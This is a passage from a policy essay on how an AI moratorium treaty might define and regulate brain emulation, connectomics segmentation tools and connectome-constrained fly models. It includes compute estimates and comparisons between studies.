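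A laboratory that fitted its model's parameters could instead argue that the guidelines exclude the model as a physics simulation. The exclusion covers simulations, such as weather forecasts, in which machine learning only estimates values for "established physics models", and the voltage equation for a neuron is physics in much the same sense. But the exclusion is limited to systems with little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their own output, and the guidelines treat many years of settled use as a sign that a system qualifies. A model of a small circuit might fit that description, but a human brain emulation would not.

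The Act also excludes AI developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", as well as research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service. These exemptions cover most emulation research today, but their limits are vague. Article 3 doesn't define scientific research, and stakeholders have asked the European Commission to clarify how the exemptions work in practice. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally, as an emulation laboratory probably would.

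A moratorium couldn't copy these exclusions. An AI company's largest training run takes place before release, so an exclusion for pre-release development would exempt the activity a moratorium is supposed to stop. The "sole purpose" wording makes exemption depend on a laboratory's purpose, which the laboratory can change without changing its model.

### Which research the drafts restrict

The two draft treaties differ much more in their research clauses than in their definitions. Both clauses are in Article VIII, but the MIRI draft agreement's is narrower than the book-site draft's.

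| | Book-site draft (undated) | MIRI draft agreement (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Restricts any improvement to frontier methods that makes models more capable or AI more efficient | Restricts improvements for general-purpose systems that add significant capability or cut computation dramatically |
| Other approaches to AI | Restricts all "paradigms beyond machine learning" | Restricts them where they would materially advance towards superintelligence |
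| Specific applications | No exception | Permits and encourages them if they don't advance general cognitive capabilities |
| More efficient AI chips | Restricts their design | Restricts their design |

An emulation project would have trouble staying outside the book-site clause. If it found a better way to train networks, it could be improving the methods that AI companies use. If it avoided machine learning altogether, it would probably be working on a paradigm beyond machine learning. The clause therefore applies most clearly to a project that relies entirely on measurement, without fitting any parameters to data, the kind most likely to produce a faithful copy. Officials could still classify the project as Controlled and let it continue under monitoring.

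The MIRI draft agreement is more permissive toward small projects. A model of the mouse visual system for studying blindness would probably qualify as a specific application, since the agreement's examples include medical diagnosis and scientific discovery. A complete human emulation would not, because it is supposed to reproduce general cognition. In their notes, Scher and colleagues list connectomics and brain-inspired AI among the paradigms that the agreement might restrict later if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Connectomics is an odd entry in that list, because most of it maps tissue and produces no AI system.

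If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the boundary of restricted research immediately. The new boundary would last thirty days unless the United States and China approved it for longer. Once officials had classified research as Banned, member countries could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Neither draft includes a criterion those officials could use to recognise an emulation.

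### What separates an emulation from a simulation

The requirement that an emulation give the right outputs for the right reasons has a precise form. Suppose *x* is the state of a brain at some moment, *u* is the input it receives, and *F* is the rule that takes the brain to its next state. The model has its own rule, *G*, and a translation *m* turns each brain state into the corresponding model state. The model emulates the brain if

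*m*(*F*(*x*, *u*)) ≈ *G*(*m*(*x*), *u*)

for the states and inputs that matter. In words, if you let the brain run for a moment and then translate the result, you get nearly the same answer as if you translate first and then run the model. This should also hold after an intervention. If silencing certain neurons stops a fly from grooming, silencing their counterparts should stop the model from grooming. A simulation only has to produce similar behaviour.

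The translation *m* determines the level of detail. If *m* keeps spikes but ignores ion channels, the model may be an excellent emulation of spiking and still be useless for predicting how a drug affects those channels. A law would have to specify a level. No model will ever qualify if the level is too fine, but if it is too coarse, a language model trained on someone's emails might qualify as an emulation of that person's typing.

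A court or agency could use five tests to tell a brain emulation from an AI system. They concern the model's origin, its wiring, the source of its parameters, its match to the brain and its general capability.

### Origin in a scanned brain

The simplest test is whether the model came from a scan of a real brain. An agency would need the tissue records, the original images and a log that links each model neuron to a cell in those images. It could pick neurons at random and trace them again.

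A test based on origin ignores later changes to the system. A company could join a hundred copies of a scanned mouse cortex and train them to write software, and the result would still pass because every neuron came from a brain. A strict version of the test would also exclude a harmless worm emulation that combined data from several worms, as the first worm connectome did.

### Structural correspondence

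This test compares the model's wiring with the connectome. Let *p* be the share of the model's connections that also exist in the brain, and *r* the share of the brain's connections that also exist in the model. A law could require both to exceed, say, 90 percent. Both thresholds are necessary because a model with only one connection would have a *p* of 100 percent if that connection were correct, and a model that connected every neuron to every other would have an *r* of 100 percent. The agency would need the model's full wiring table and an estimate of the errors in the connectome.

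A network can pass with perfect scores and still be an ordinary AI system. If engineers keep the measured wiring but set the strength of every synapse by training the network to play a video game, *p* and *r* don't change. But researchers studying Alzheimer's disease might delete a third of the synapses from a good emulation to see which abilities are lost first. Their model would fail the test because *r* would fall to about 67 percent, although nobody has a reason to prohibit it.

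### The share of measured parameters

An agency could ask how many of the model's parameters the laboratory measured and how many it fitted. It would need a record of the source of every value and, for fitted values, the target the laboratory fitted them to.

The resulting percentage depends heavily on what counts as a parameter. Suppose a model has 1,000 neurons, and so a million possible connections, of which 50,000 exist, and the laboratory fitted the strengths of all 50,000. The share of parameters that are measured is 95 percent if each absent connection counts as a measured zero, which a laboratory's lawyers would prefer, and zero if only the strengths of existing connections count.

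Even an honest count of measured values would give some misleading results. The hundred joined copies of mouse cortex could score well because almost all their values were measured, even with a small trained layer to turn their activity into text. A fly emulation whose synaptic strengths were fitted to recordings of the same fly would score badly, however well it predicted the fly's behaviour. The fitting target recorded in the ledger is more informative than the percentage of measured values, because it shows whether the laboratory fitted a value to a brain's activity or to a task score.

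### Match to the original under new conditions

The most direct test, which researchers already use, is whether the model responds as the original brain does to stimuli and interventions that nobody used to fit it. The agency could withhold some of the recordings until the laboratory had submitted its model. No brain responds exactly the same way twice, so a fair benchmark would be how well one recording of an animal predicts another recording of the same animal under the same conditions. Interventions matter because models that match the same recordings can still differ internally.

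This test is much easier to apply to a fly than to a person. Biologists can silence chosen neurons in living flies and breed many similar flies. With a human, the laboratory would have to make all its recordings before the scan destroyed the brain, and ethical limits would rule out most interventions. Two exact copies of a brain would also diverge as small random differences accumulated, so after a while the test would have to compare patterns of behaviour instead of individual spikes.

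Requiring an emulation to match the animal closely wouldn't ensure that it is safe. A very accurate emulation of mouse cortex would pass such a test, and an AI developer could then use it as a component. An early project might copy a fly's wiring accurately and still predict its behaviour badly because nobody had measured the hormones involved. A law that required a close match from the start would therefore prohibit the research needed to achieve one.

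### Limits on general capability

A capability limit restricts what a model can do, regardless of where it came from. The EU Act's definition of a general-purpose model offers some wording for such a limit. It covers models that show "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It gives no score at which generality becomes significant, so an agency would have to choose a set of tasks and a pass mark.

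The agency would also need to know how much the model could improve. An untrained piece of emulated cortex might fail every task today and master them after a week of training. If the agency trained the model to find out, it would be doing the development that the moratorium prohibits. It could run a small trial in a secure facility and compare the result with an ordinary network of the same size, but this might miss an advantage that appeared only at a larger scale.

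The limit would allow a small, unimpressive model that contained a highly efficient learning rule, which might be more useful to an AI developer than a capable model with no new ideas. It would also exclude every faithful human emulation, because people have general capabilities. That is a serious defect for anyone who wants a moratorium to exempt human emulation.

### Four hard cases

The tests' results differ most for models that are partly brain and partly something else. The table assumes each case began with a good scan and mostly measured parameters.

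| | Origin | Structure | Measured share | Match | Capability limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human copy retrained on text | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Human emulation with one region replaced by a trained network | Pass | Partial | Partial | Depends on the intervention | Fail |
| Fly network with a shuffled connectome | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Composite of many people's brains | Unclear | Fail | Pass | No original | Fail |

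Suppose engineers train an accurate copy of a person's brain to predict the next word in billions of pages of text, changing only the strengths of existing synapses. The scan is as good as before and the wiring is unchanged, but the copy has become a language model with an unusual design. Reading a book also changes a person's synapses, but the brain's own learning rule makes those changes, whereas here an outside program adjusts the synapses to reduce prediction error. An agency could see this in an up-to-date ledger but not in the original scan.

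Suppose a scan damages the hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories, and the laboratory trains a network to replace it. The network is a kind of prosthesis if it is trained to match the recorded activity of that person's hippocampus, but an upgrade if it is trained to get the highest possible score on a memory test, even though the design might be the same in both cases. A laboratory could also replace one region after another. If each version kept 95 percent of the one before, only about 60 percent of the original would remain after ten rounds, so an agency should always compare the latest version with the scan.

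An agency could require every project to compare its emulation with a control network made by shuffling the connectome, so that each neuron keeps its number of connections but has randomly chosen partners. If the shuffled network can be fitted to predict a fly's activity as well as the real wiring does, the real wiring has contributed nothing to the prediction, and the supposed emulation is little more than an ordinary fitted network. An agency that required this test would also have to permit the shuffled network, at least for this purpose, even though it is useless as an emulation.

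A composite emulation built from many people's brains has no original to compare it with, so nobody can check whether it thinks like a particular person. The hope that an emulation would have human values also depends on its being a copy of someone. A builder could choose the best memory from one brain and the fastest learning from another, which is closer to designing an AI system than to copying a person. A composite fly carries little of this risk, and biologists often want to study a typical animal. A law could reasonably accept composites of small animals but require a human emulation to come from one identifiable person.

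### Combining the tests

Requiring a system to pass only one of the five tests would be too lenient, because the copy retrained on text passes two. Requiring all five would exclude too many genuine emulations. If each test wrongly rejected a tenth of them, and the errors were independent, the five together would reject 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. In practice, the capability limit alone would reject every human emulation.

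The tests make more sense at different stages of a project. The origin and structure tests should come first, because they need only the scan and the wiring table, and without that scan and table there is nothing to compare the model with. During fitting, the laboratory should keep a ledger and use only brain recordings as targets. Training the model to perform a task would need separate approval. Once the model runs, the laboratory should show that it predicts the effects of new stimuli and interventions better than a shuffled version does. An early model could pass with a modest score, so the rule wouldn't prohibit a project for being unfinished.

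The capability limit should always apply to animal models and partial human emulations, because an accurate emulation of a piece of cortex can pass every other test and still be useful to an AI developer. A complete human emulation would need an exception to the limit, and to grant one the agency should require a much closer match to one identifiable person. Approval should cover only the version the agency examined, so that retraining or replacing a region would require a new decision.

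Even this combination would control only the model. If a team studying a fly emulation that passed all five tests discovered a cheaper way to train AI, it could write the method down and use it without the emulation.

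## Deep-learning tools used to map brains

Most of the neural networks that connectomics laboratories train are tools for turning microscope images into a connectome, not models of brains. Tests that compare a model with a brain therefore don't apply to them, but a moratorium would still need a rule for training them.

### From images to a wiring diagram

A microscope photographs each section of tissue as many overlapping tiles. Software stitches the tiles together, then shifts and warps each section until it lines up with its neighbours. The result is a three-dimensional image made of voxels (3D pixels), each often about 10 nanometres across. A missing or badly aligned section can make every thin fibre that crosses it look broken in the image.

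Segmentation then assigns the voxels to cells. One method first looks for boundaries using a U-Net, a convolutional network that combines fine detail with a wider view. The U-Net estimates how likely it is that two neighbouring voxels belong to the same cell, and low values suggest a membrane. Another program grows small fragments outwards until they meet at these boundaries. In *Local shape descriptors for neuron segmentation*, the network also learns to predict the shape of the object around each voxel, which adds almost no computation. The software processes the volume in blocks, so many computers can share the work.

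Flood-filling networks, which Michał Januszewski and colleagues at Google published in 2018, trace one cell at a time. The program starts from a point inside a cell. The network receives a small window of the image and the current estimate of which voxels belong to the cell, and returns a better estimate. If the cell continues past the edge of the window, the program moves the window in that direction and repeats the step until the traced region stops growing.

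Both methods leave most neurons in pieces. The software therefore scores pairs of touching fragments and joins those that score above a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the software joins fragments of different cells (a merge error), and if it is too high, the software leaves one cell in several pieces (a split error). Merge errors usually take longer to fix, so teams tend to set the threshold high and accept more splits.

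Another network finds the synapses. It has to detect the contact between two cells and identify which cell sends the signal, usually from the cluster of tiny vesicles on the sending side.

Proofreaders correct the remaining errors. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes how they do this for flies. They first separate cells that the software has wrongly merged, then accept or reject each suggested join. Finally, they search for the neuron that each orphan, a fragment belonging to no identified neuron, came from. A proofreader gets through about 200 orphans a day. The image of the male fly nervous system used in the paper had 160 trillion voxels, which a flood-filling network had divided into about 90 million segments, too many for people to check them all.

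### How accurate the tools are

Automatic tracing can be very good at keeping cells apart. In *The songbird basal ganglia connectome*, an expert reviewed 500 neurons of one common type and found that only six (1.2 percent) had merged with another cell or a piece of axon. Long axons still came out in fragments. Larger projects need many corrections. According to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, proofreaders had made 1,046,656 edits to the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex by September 2024, and some of its neurons were still much less complete than others.

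Those corrections also serve as training data. Huang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 40,000 decisions that proofreaders had already made about suggested joins, then tested it on 20,000 others. Only a fifth of the suggestions were correct. The network found 90 percent of the correct ones, and about 90 percent of those it selected were correct, so proofreaders could get nearly all the benefit by checking a fifth of the list. The team then ran the network on a million unexamined orphan fragments. It attached 200,000 of them without human review, at an expected error rate below 3 percent, saving about four person-years of work. But the share of synapses with both partners identified rose by only 1.3 percentage points, because each fragment contained few synapses.

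The largest reported saving comes from PATHFINDER, Google's tracing tool. Schons gives its proofreading rate as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that adding millions of artificial axons to PATHFINDER's training data cut errors by 4.4 percent, equivalent to 157 person-years of proofreading for a mouse brain. The artificial axons came from MoGen, a generative model trained on 1,795 mouse axons. These figures imply a total of about 3,600 person-years, close to the estimate from Schons's rate, but the two estimates are not independent because both come from Google's tool.

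*ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) also tested several general-purpose language models that accept images, using pictures of neuron fragments. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the right join from two candidates about 80 percent of the time, but the models generally struggled to spot merge errors. A specialised network now does much better. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) collected 716,485 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, and reports that a single network trained on them matches human accuracy on both split and merge errors.

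*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares general and specialised models on the same collection. Its measure, balanced accuracy, weights "yes" and "no" cases equally, so guessing scores 50 percent. The team gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 four worked examples before each question. They fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small image network, on mouse and fly data only.

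| Balanced accuracy, % | Mouse splits | Mouse merges | Fly splits | Fly merges | Human merges | Zebrafish merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.1 | 65.7 | 74.4 | 67.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 66.4 | 61.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 4 12B, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 83.4 | 85.2 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 82.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 94.9 | 85.9 | 90.1 | 79.7 | 66.9 | 74.7 |

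The small network was better on the species it had trained on, and cheaper to run. Gemma was clearly better at finding merge errors in new species, but not split errors. After fine-tuning on the full collection, Gemma reached 95.0 percent on splits and 90.9 percent on merges. The best-known fly connectome took about three million edits, and a tool that got 95 percent of those decisions right would still make 150,000 mistakes.

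### What a ban would do to the field

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading a mouse connectome might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. The $7–21 billion proofreading estimate that Schons cites is the cost of this labour, which would remain even after neural networks had traced the cells.

Without those networks, people would have to trace every cell by hand. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, note that the first worm connectome, with only about 300 neurons, took a decade this way, and they call manual analysis of today's datasets an "insurmountable bottleneck". Some software, such as the tool in *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025), corrects errors with hand-written rules instead of a trained network, but it starts from a segmentation that machine learning produced.

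Even with segmentation, larger neurons take people much longer to proofread. Schons gives 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron, which comes to about 30 person-years for 140,000 neurons, close to the 33 person-years that Brown, Kirjner and colleagues cite for the complete fly brain. A mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. If all 70 million mouse neurons took 40 hours each, the total would be 1.4 million person-years, fourteen times Wellcome's figure. The two estimates probably assume different standards of completeness, but either would put a mouse connectome beyond any ordinary research budget.

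A ban only on new training would do less damage, since laboratories could keep using PATHFINDER. At the rate per person-year implied by the Wellcome figures, 3,700 person-years would cost about $260–780 million. That is still more than the $100 million Schons hopes the whole map will cost. His figure also depends on expansion microscopy and protein barcodes, and laboratories have to train new networks to read the resulting images.

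### How much computation they use

A rough calculation shows how small the training runs are. The original flood-filling design had about half a million weights and a window of 33 × 33 × 17 voxels, or about 18,500 in all. A convolutional network applies each weight at every position in the window, with one multiplication and one addition each time, so one pass takes about

2 × 500,000 × 18,500 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

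Backpropagation roughly triples this. Training on 100 million windows, a generous allowance, would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring begins under the MIRI draft agreement, and less than a hundred-thousandth of the agreement's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Fine-tuning a language model for proofreading takes little more compute. Li and colleagues kept Gemma's original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, which takes about four operations per parameter for each token (a piece of text or image). If each of the 531,734 training examples is 500 tokens long, one pass through the data takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

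Running the tools on a whole brain takes far more compute. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives the volume of a mouse brain as about 500 cubic millimetres. With voxels 10 nanometres on a side, that is 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, or 500 petabytes at one byte each. If the flood-filling program moves its window 8 voxels at a time within a section and 4 in depth, it makes one pass for every 256 voxels. This takes about 7 × 10⁷ FLOP per voxel, or 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the brain.

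Newer methods could reduce this greatly. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) says that members of his team at E11 Bio used local shape descriptors to design segmentation models that are 100 times more efficient, though this is the developer's own claim. The table applies the claimed gain to the mouse and shows how long each job would take on sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could stay undeclared under the draft, if they always ran at their full rated speed.

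| Job | FLOP | Time on sixteen H100s | Counts as training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a flood-filling network | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 6 minutes | Yes |
| Fine-tune Gemma 4 12B for proofreading | 10¹⁹ | 13 minutes | Yes |
| Segment the male fly nervous system by flood-filling | 10²² | 8 days | No |
| Segment a mouse brain, 100 times more efficiently | 4 × 10²³ | 9 months | No |
| Segment a mouse brain by flood-filling | 4 × 10²⁵ | 71 years | No |

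In practice each job would take several times longer. The mouse estimate could also be too low. At $3 an hour for an H100, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly $30 million if the chips ran at full speed, whereas Payne, adapting Wellcome's figures, budgets $400 million a year for two years for alignment and segmentation. Laboratories already use supercomputers for this work. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AI-Guided Brain Mapping* describes runs on up to 1,024 nodes of Aurora to segment a trillion voxels, whereas a mouse brain has 500,000 times as many.

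A training threshold would not count the computation spent on segmentation. The hardware limit would probably cover it, unless laboratories divided the work. Segmentation splits easily into blocks, and Wellcome expects the software stages of a mouse project to be spread across many more centres than the imaging. Ten laboratories, each with an undeclared cluster, could share the more efficient job and finish in about a month at full speed. This would do little harm if they really were segmenting a brain. Inspectors would have more reason to worry about a single large facility, because 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about twelve times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. They would need a way to check what the facility's chips were computing.

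### Four rules for training narrow tools

A moratorium could freeze existing models, allow any training below a threshold, approve a list of architectures and data, or license each training run. These rules differ most in how they treat new microscopes, general vision models, and language-model agents that proofread.

| | New microscope | General vision model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
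| Freeze | Prevents retraining | Permits existing models | Permits existing models, without fine-tuning |
| Threshold | Permits retraining | Permits fine-tuning; may catch training from scratch | Permits fine-tuning; would probably catch training from scratch |
| Approved list | Permits retraining if the list covers the new images | Excludes it unless its starting weights are listed | Excludes it unless the base model is listed |
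| Licence for each run | Permits retraining after a delay | Decides case by case | Decides case by case |

A freeze would prevent improvements that might make large connectomes affordable, though it is the easiest rule to state. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* had to train flood-filling networks for images of expanded tissue. E11 Bio's barcode images have many colour channels, which Payne says existing segmentation models are not designed to use.

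A freeze would also push laboratories towards general-purpose AI, which would be a strange result for an AI moratorium. Large general models can sometimes handle a new task without training. *Probe-EM* (2026) checks possible joins with NeuroSAM 2, apparently based on Meta's general image-segmentation model SAM 2. It needs no training for the task and reduced manual proofreading time by 33.4 percent. A laboratory that couldn't train a small network might instead send its images to Claude or GPT and accept lower accuracy.

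A compute threshold would allow nearly all the retraining that laboratories need. *Bootstrapping Dense 3D Segmentations from Sparse 2D Annotations* shows that some segmentation models can start from about ten minutes of human annotation, though more annotation gives better results. The threshold would matter more for general models. Training a 12-billion-parameter language model on ten trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, at about six operations per parameter per token. The MIRI draft agreement would allow a training run of that size only with approval. Fine-tuning the finished model for proofreading would fall far below the threshold, so a rule that counted only the fine-tuning would ignore almost all the computation behind the model's abilities.

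An approved list could permit U-Nets, flood-filling networks and small vision transformers if laboratories trained them only on images of nervous tissue. Such a list would quickly go out of date. For example, a list of segmentation architectures would leave out MoGen, which improves segmentation but generates three-dimensional shapes by flow matching, a method that other developers use to generate pictures. A strict limit on training data would also exclude the specialised networks that Li and colleagues tested, because all of them started from weights trained on ordinary photographs.

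Limiting training data is still more useful than limiting architecture. A transformer can segment axons or write software, depending on its training data, but a network trained only on images of brain tissue is unlikely to learn to write software. An agency could allow a few named sets of starting weights and treat any network that starts from them and is trained further on tissue images as a narrow tool.

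Licensing each run could accommodate new methods, but it would be slow. Li and colleagues fine-tuned nineteen open models for the synapse tasks alone, and Huang and colleagues want to retrain their network repeatedly as proofreaders supply new decisions. If each run needed a month's review, retraining would always lag behind the proofreaders' decisions. A licence for a whole project, with limits on its data and total computation, would avoid most of this delay.

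An agent needs a different rule because the main concern is what it can already do. In the tests described above, models only answered separate questions about images. An agent would operate the proofreading software itself, perhaps for hours, and a system capable of that could probably do other work too. The agency would have to approve the base model and restrict the agent's access to other software, however little training the laboratory added.

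For ordinary segmentation networks, a threshold combined with a limit on data seems better than the other options. The MIRI draft agreement would already allow developers to train these networks without a report, unless its separate restrictions on research covered the method. An agency could then require licences only for projects that use general models or need more computation.

### What a segmentation advance could give to general AI

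The U-Net is the clearest example of a segmentation tool that later became important elsewhere. Olaf Ronneberger, Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox introduced it in 2015 for biomedical images and tested it partly by segmenting neurons in electron-microscope pictures. Five years later, researchers used a U-Net to remove noise in an influential diffusion model, and it became a standard part of AI image generators. The LessWrong memo that classified AI advances by how much neuroscience contributed to them put diffusion models under "None". That classification is fair if only knowledge about brains counts, but it leaves out the tools neuroscientists use.

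More recently, ideas have mostly moved from general AI into connectomics, including vision transformers, flow matching and language models. Advances made within connectomics tend to concern problems such as following a thin branching object through a huge three-dimensional image, or learning from a small number of expert corrections. Better solutions to these problems could help with medical scans and perhaps robot vision, but would be less likely to help an AI system reason or plan.

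A general method for learning from far fewer examples would be a more serious concern, because AI developers could use it for many other tasks. If a segmentation team found one, limits on the team's training data would not stop others from applying the method to text.

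## Brain-wiring models whose missing values are found by training

A connectome can't be simulated until someone supplies the values missing from the microscope images. Researchers often find those values with the same training methods that AI developers use, so a moratorium could easily prohibit this work by accident.

A connectome doesn't directly show the strength of each synapse or its sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Researchers infer the sign from the chemical that the sending cell releases, and sometimes they have to guess it. They also lack each cell's resting voltage and time constant, which determines how quickly the cell responds. Fly connectomes omit gap junctions, through which some cells exchange current directly. No wiring diagram records the neuropeptides and other chemicals that spread beyond a synapse and change how whole circuits behave.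 In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) called even models with the best available wiring "necessarily underconstrained".

Backpropagation can estimate some of the missing values. The modeller keeps the wiring fixed and trains only the unknown values, starting from arbitrary guesses. Because the model runs over time, the calculation goes back through every earlier moment of the run as well as through the connections. Training can adjust only the values that appear in the model's equations. If the modeller has left out neuropeptides, training may compensate by giving some synapses the wrong strength.

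Three fly studies published in 2024 show how much the amount of fitting can vary.

### A visual system trained to detect motion

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled part of the optic lobe, which processes signals from the fly's eye. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Apart from the light reaching the photoreceptors, each neuron follows

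τ · dV/dt = −V + V_rest + Σ α · σ · N · f(V_j),

where the sum runs over every neuron *j* that connects to it. N is the number of synapses, which comes from the connectome. σ is the sign, +1 or −1, which comes mostly from data on gene activity. The function f sets negative voltages to zero. Training finds the rest: a strength per synapse, α, for each of 604 connected pairs of cell types, and a time constant and resting voltage for each type. That makes 734 fitted values, because the team counted one cell type twice.

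The paper also calculates how many values the team would have had to fit if it had known or assumed less.

| What the modeller knows or assumes | Values to fit |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| The circuit repeats identically across the eye | 3,046,355 |
| Neurons connect only within five columns of each other | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 pairs of cell types found in the connectome connect | 55,185 |
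| Strength is proportional to the number of synapses | 734 |

The largest reduction comes from assuming that the circuit repeats. This is nearly true of the optic lobe but would be a poor assumption for much of the rest of the brain. The last two steps come from the connectome and together reduce the number about 500-fold.

The team trained the model on 23 sequences from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film. The task was to estimate optic flow, the speed and direction in which each part of the image moves. A small conventional network, the decoder, converted the activity of 34 cell types into an estimate. The decoder receives the activity from only one moment at a time, so the brain model has to detect the motion. But the decoder's layers contain about 7,400 weights, ten times as many fitted values as the brain model.

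The researchers trained 50 versions and compared their predictions with recordings from 26 earlier studies, none of which they had used in training. The median prediction was right for all 32 cell types in which experiments had established whether brightening or darkening excites the cell. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion. Versions with random values instead of trained ones did well on brightening and darkening but badly on the direction of motion, so the wiring alone did not account for the trained models' accuracy.

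From the sizes in the paper, I estimate that training took about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for each version, or 2 × 10¹⁶ for all fifty. Monitoring under the MIRI draft agreement begins at 500,000 times that total, so only the agreement's restrictions on research could affect such a study.

### A whole brain with one fitted value

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled the whole fly brain as 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They gave every neuron the same threshold, resting voltage and time constant, all taken from earlier work on flies. They got the synapse counts from the connectome and used software predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter to set its connections as excitatory or inhibitory.

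The only free value was how far one synapse moves the receiving cell's voltage. The team set it to 0.275 millivolts so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. They didn't use backpropagation or train the model on a task.

To test the model, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 also did. The model was therefore 95 percent correct, although always predicting "no" would have been 87 percent correct. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91 percent were right. Excluding the 106-type experiment, the figure is 84 percent, which is a better guide to the model's accuracy.

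The researchers also shuffled the connection weights. The sugar neurons activated the motor neuron in every simulation with the real weights, but in only one of 100 simulations with shuffled weights.

Changing the fitted value by 30 percent in either direction reduced accuracy only to 85–88 percent. Errors about whether a neuron excites or inhibits others can matter more. The team assumed that the transmitter glutamate inhibits cells, and when they reversed this assumption, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. The model is also limited because every neuron in it is silent until stimulated, so an inhibitory neuron often has nothing to inhibit. It was also wrong about a cell type that seems to work through neuropeptides.

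### A network trained on the behaviour of altered flies

Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) built the model in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* without wiring data. It is an artificial network that takes what a courting male fly sees and predicts how he moves and sings. All the visual information passes through 23 units, each representing a type of neuron (in two cases, a pair of types) that carries signals from the optic lobe to the central brain.

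The team silenced these cell types one at a time in living male flies and recorded their courtship. During training, whenever an example came from a male with a silenced cell type, the program set the matching unit to zero. The rest of the network then had to predict the fly's behavior without that unit, which pushed each unit towards the role of its cell type.

The network has roughly 50,000 weights, judging by the sizes of its layers, and all of them were fitted rather than measured. The researchers tested it against recordings they had not used in training, from five of the cell types. After allowing for noise, the matching units explained about 35 percent of the variation in the cells' responses. This rose to about 65 percent when the researchers used some of the recordings to fit each cell type to a combination of all 23 units, so the network evidently contained more information about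 the cells than the one-to-one matching captured.

The team looked at a connectome only after the model had suggested that these cell types share inputs. In the connectome, 60 percent of the types that connect to any of these cell types connect to two or more of them.

| | Lappalainen and colleagues | Shiu and colleagues | Cowley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 45,669 | 127,400 | 23 units for groups of neurons |
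| Measured or inferred from data | Wiring, synapse counts, signs | Wiring, synapse counts, signs, typical cell properties | None |
| Fitted | 734 values, plus a decoder | 1 value, by hand | About 50,000 weights |
| Target | Motion in a film | Firing rate of one motor neuron | Courtship of normal and altered males |
| Test | Recordings from 26 studies | 164 predictions about cells and behaviour | Recordings from 5 cell types |

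### Why the same wiring can behave differently

Suppose that cells L and R see two neighbouring points, with L on the left. Both connect to a third cell, D, through ten synapses of strength 0.1. L excites D and R inhibits it, so D's output is

D = max(0, 0.1 × 10 × L − 0.1 × 10 × R) = max(0, L − R).

A spot of light takes one time step to move from one point to the other. Each cell sends a signal of 1 when the spot reaches it, but in each network one of the two cells sends it one step late.

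| D's output at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Spot moves right | Spot moves left |
|---|---|---|
| Network A: R is slow | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Network B: L is slow | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

When the spot moves left in network A, both signals reach D at step 2 and cancel. In network B they cancel when the spot moves right, so the two networks detect opposite directions even though their wiring, signs and strengths are identical.

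Both networks could still get a perfect score for reporting which way the spot moved. In network A a decoder would learn that activity in D means "right", and in network B that it means "left". A single recording of D in the real animal would show which network was correct.

Something similar happened in the motion study. A fly's T4c cells respond to upward motion. They did the same in some of the trained versions, but in others they responded to downward motion or had no preferred direction. The average task error was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, less than half a percent higher. In the downward group, two of the cell types that connect to T4c had swapped their responses to light and dark. Lappalainen and colleagues found that when they kept only the versions with the correct T4c response, those two cell types also responded correctly.

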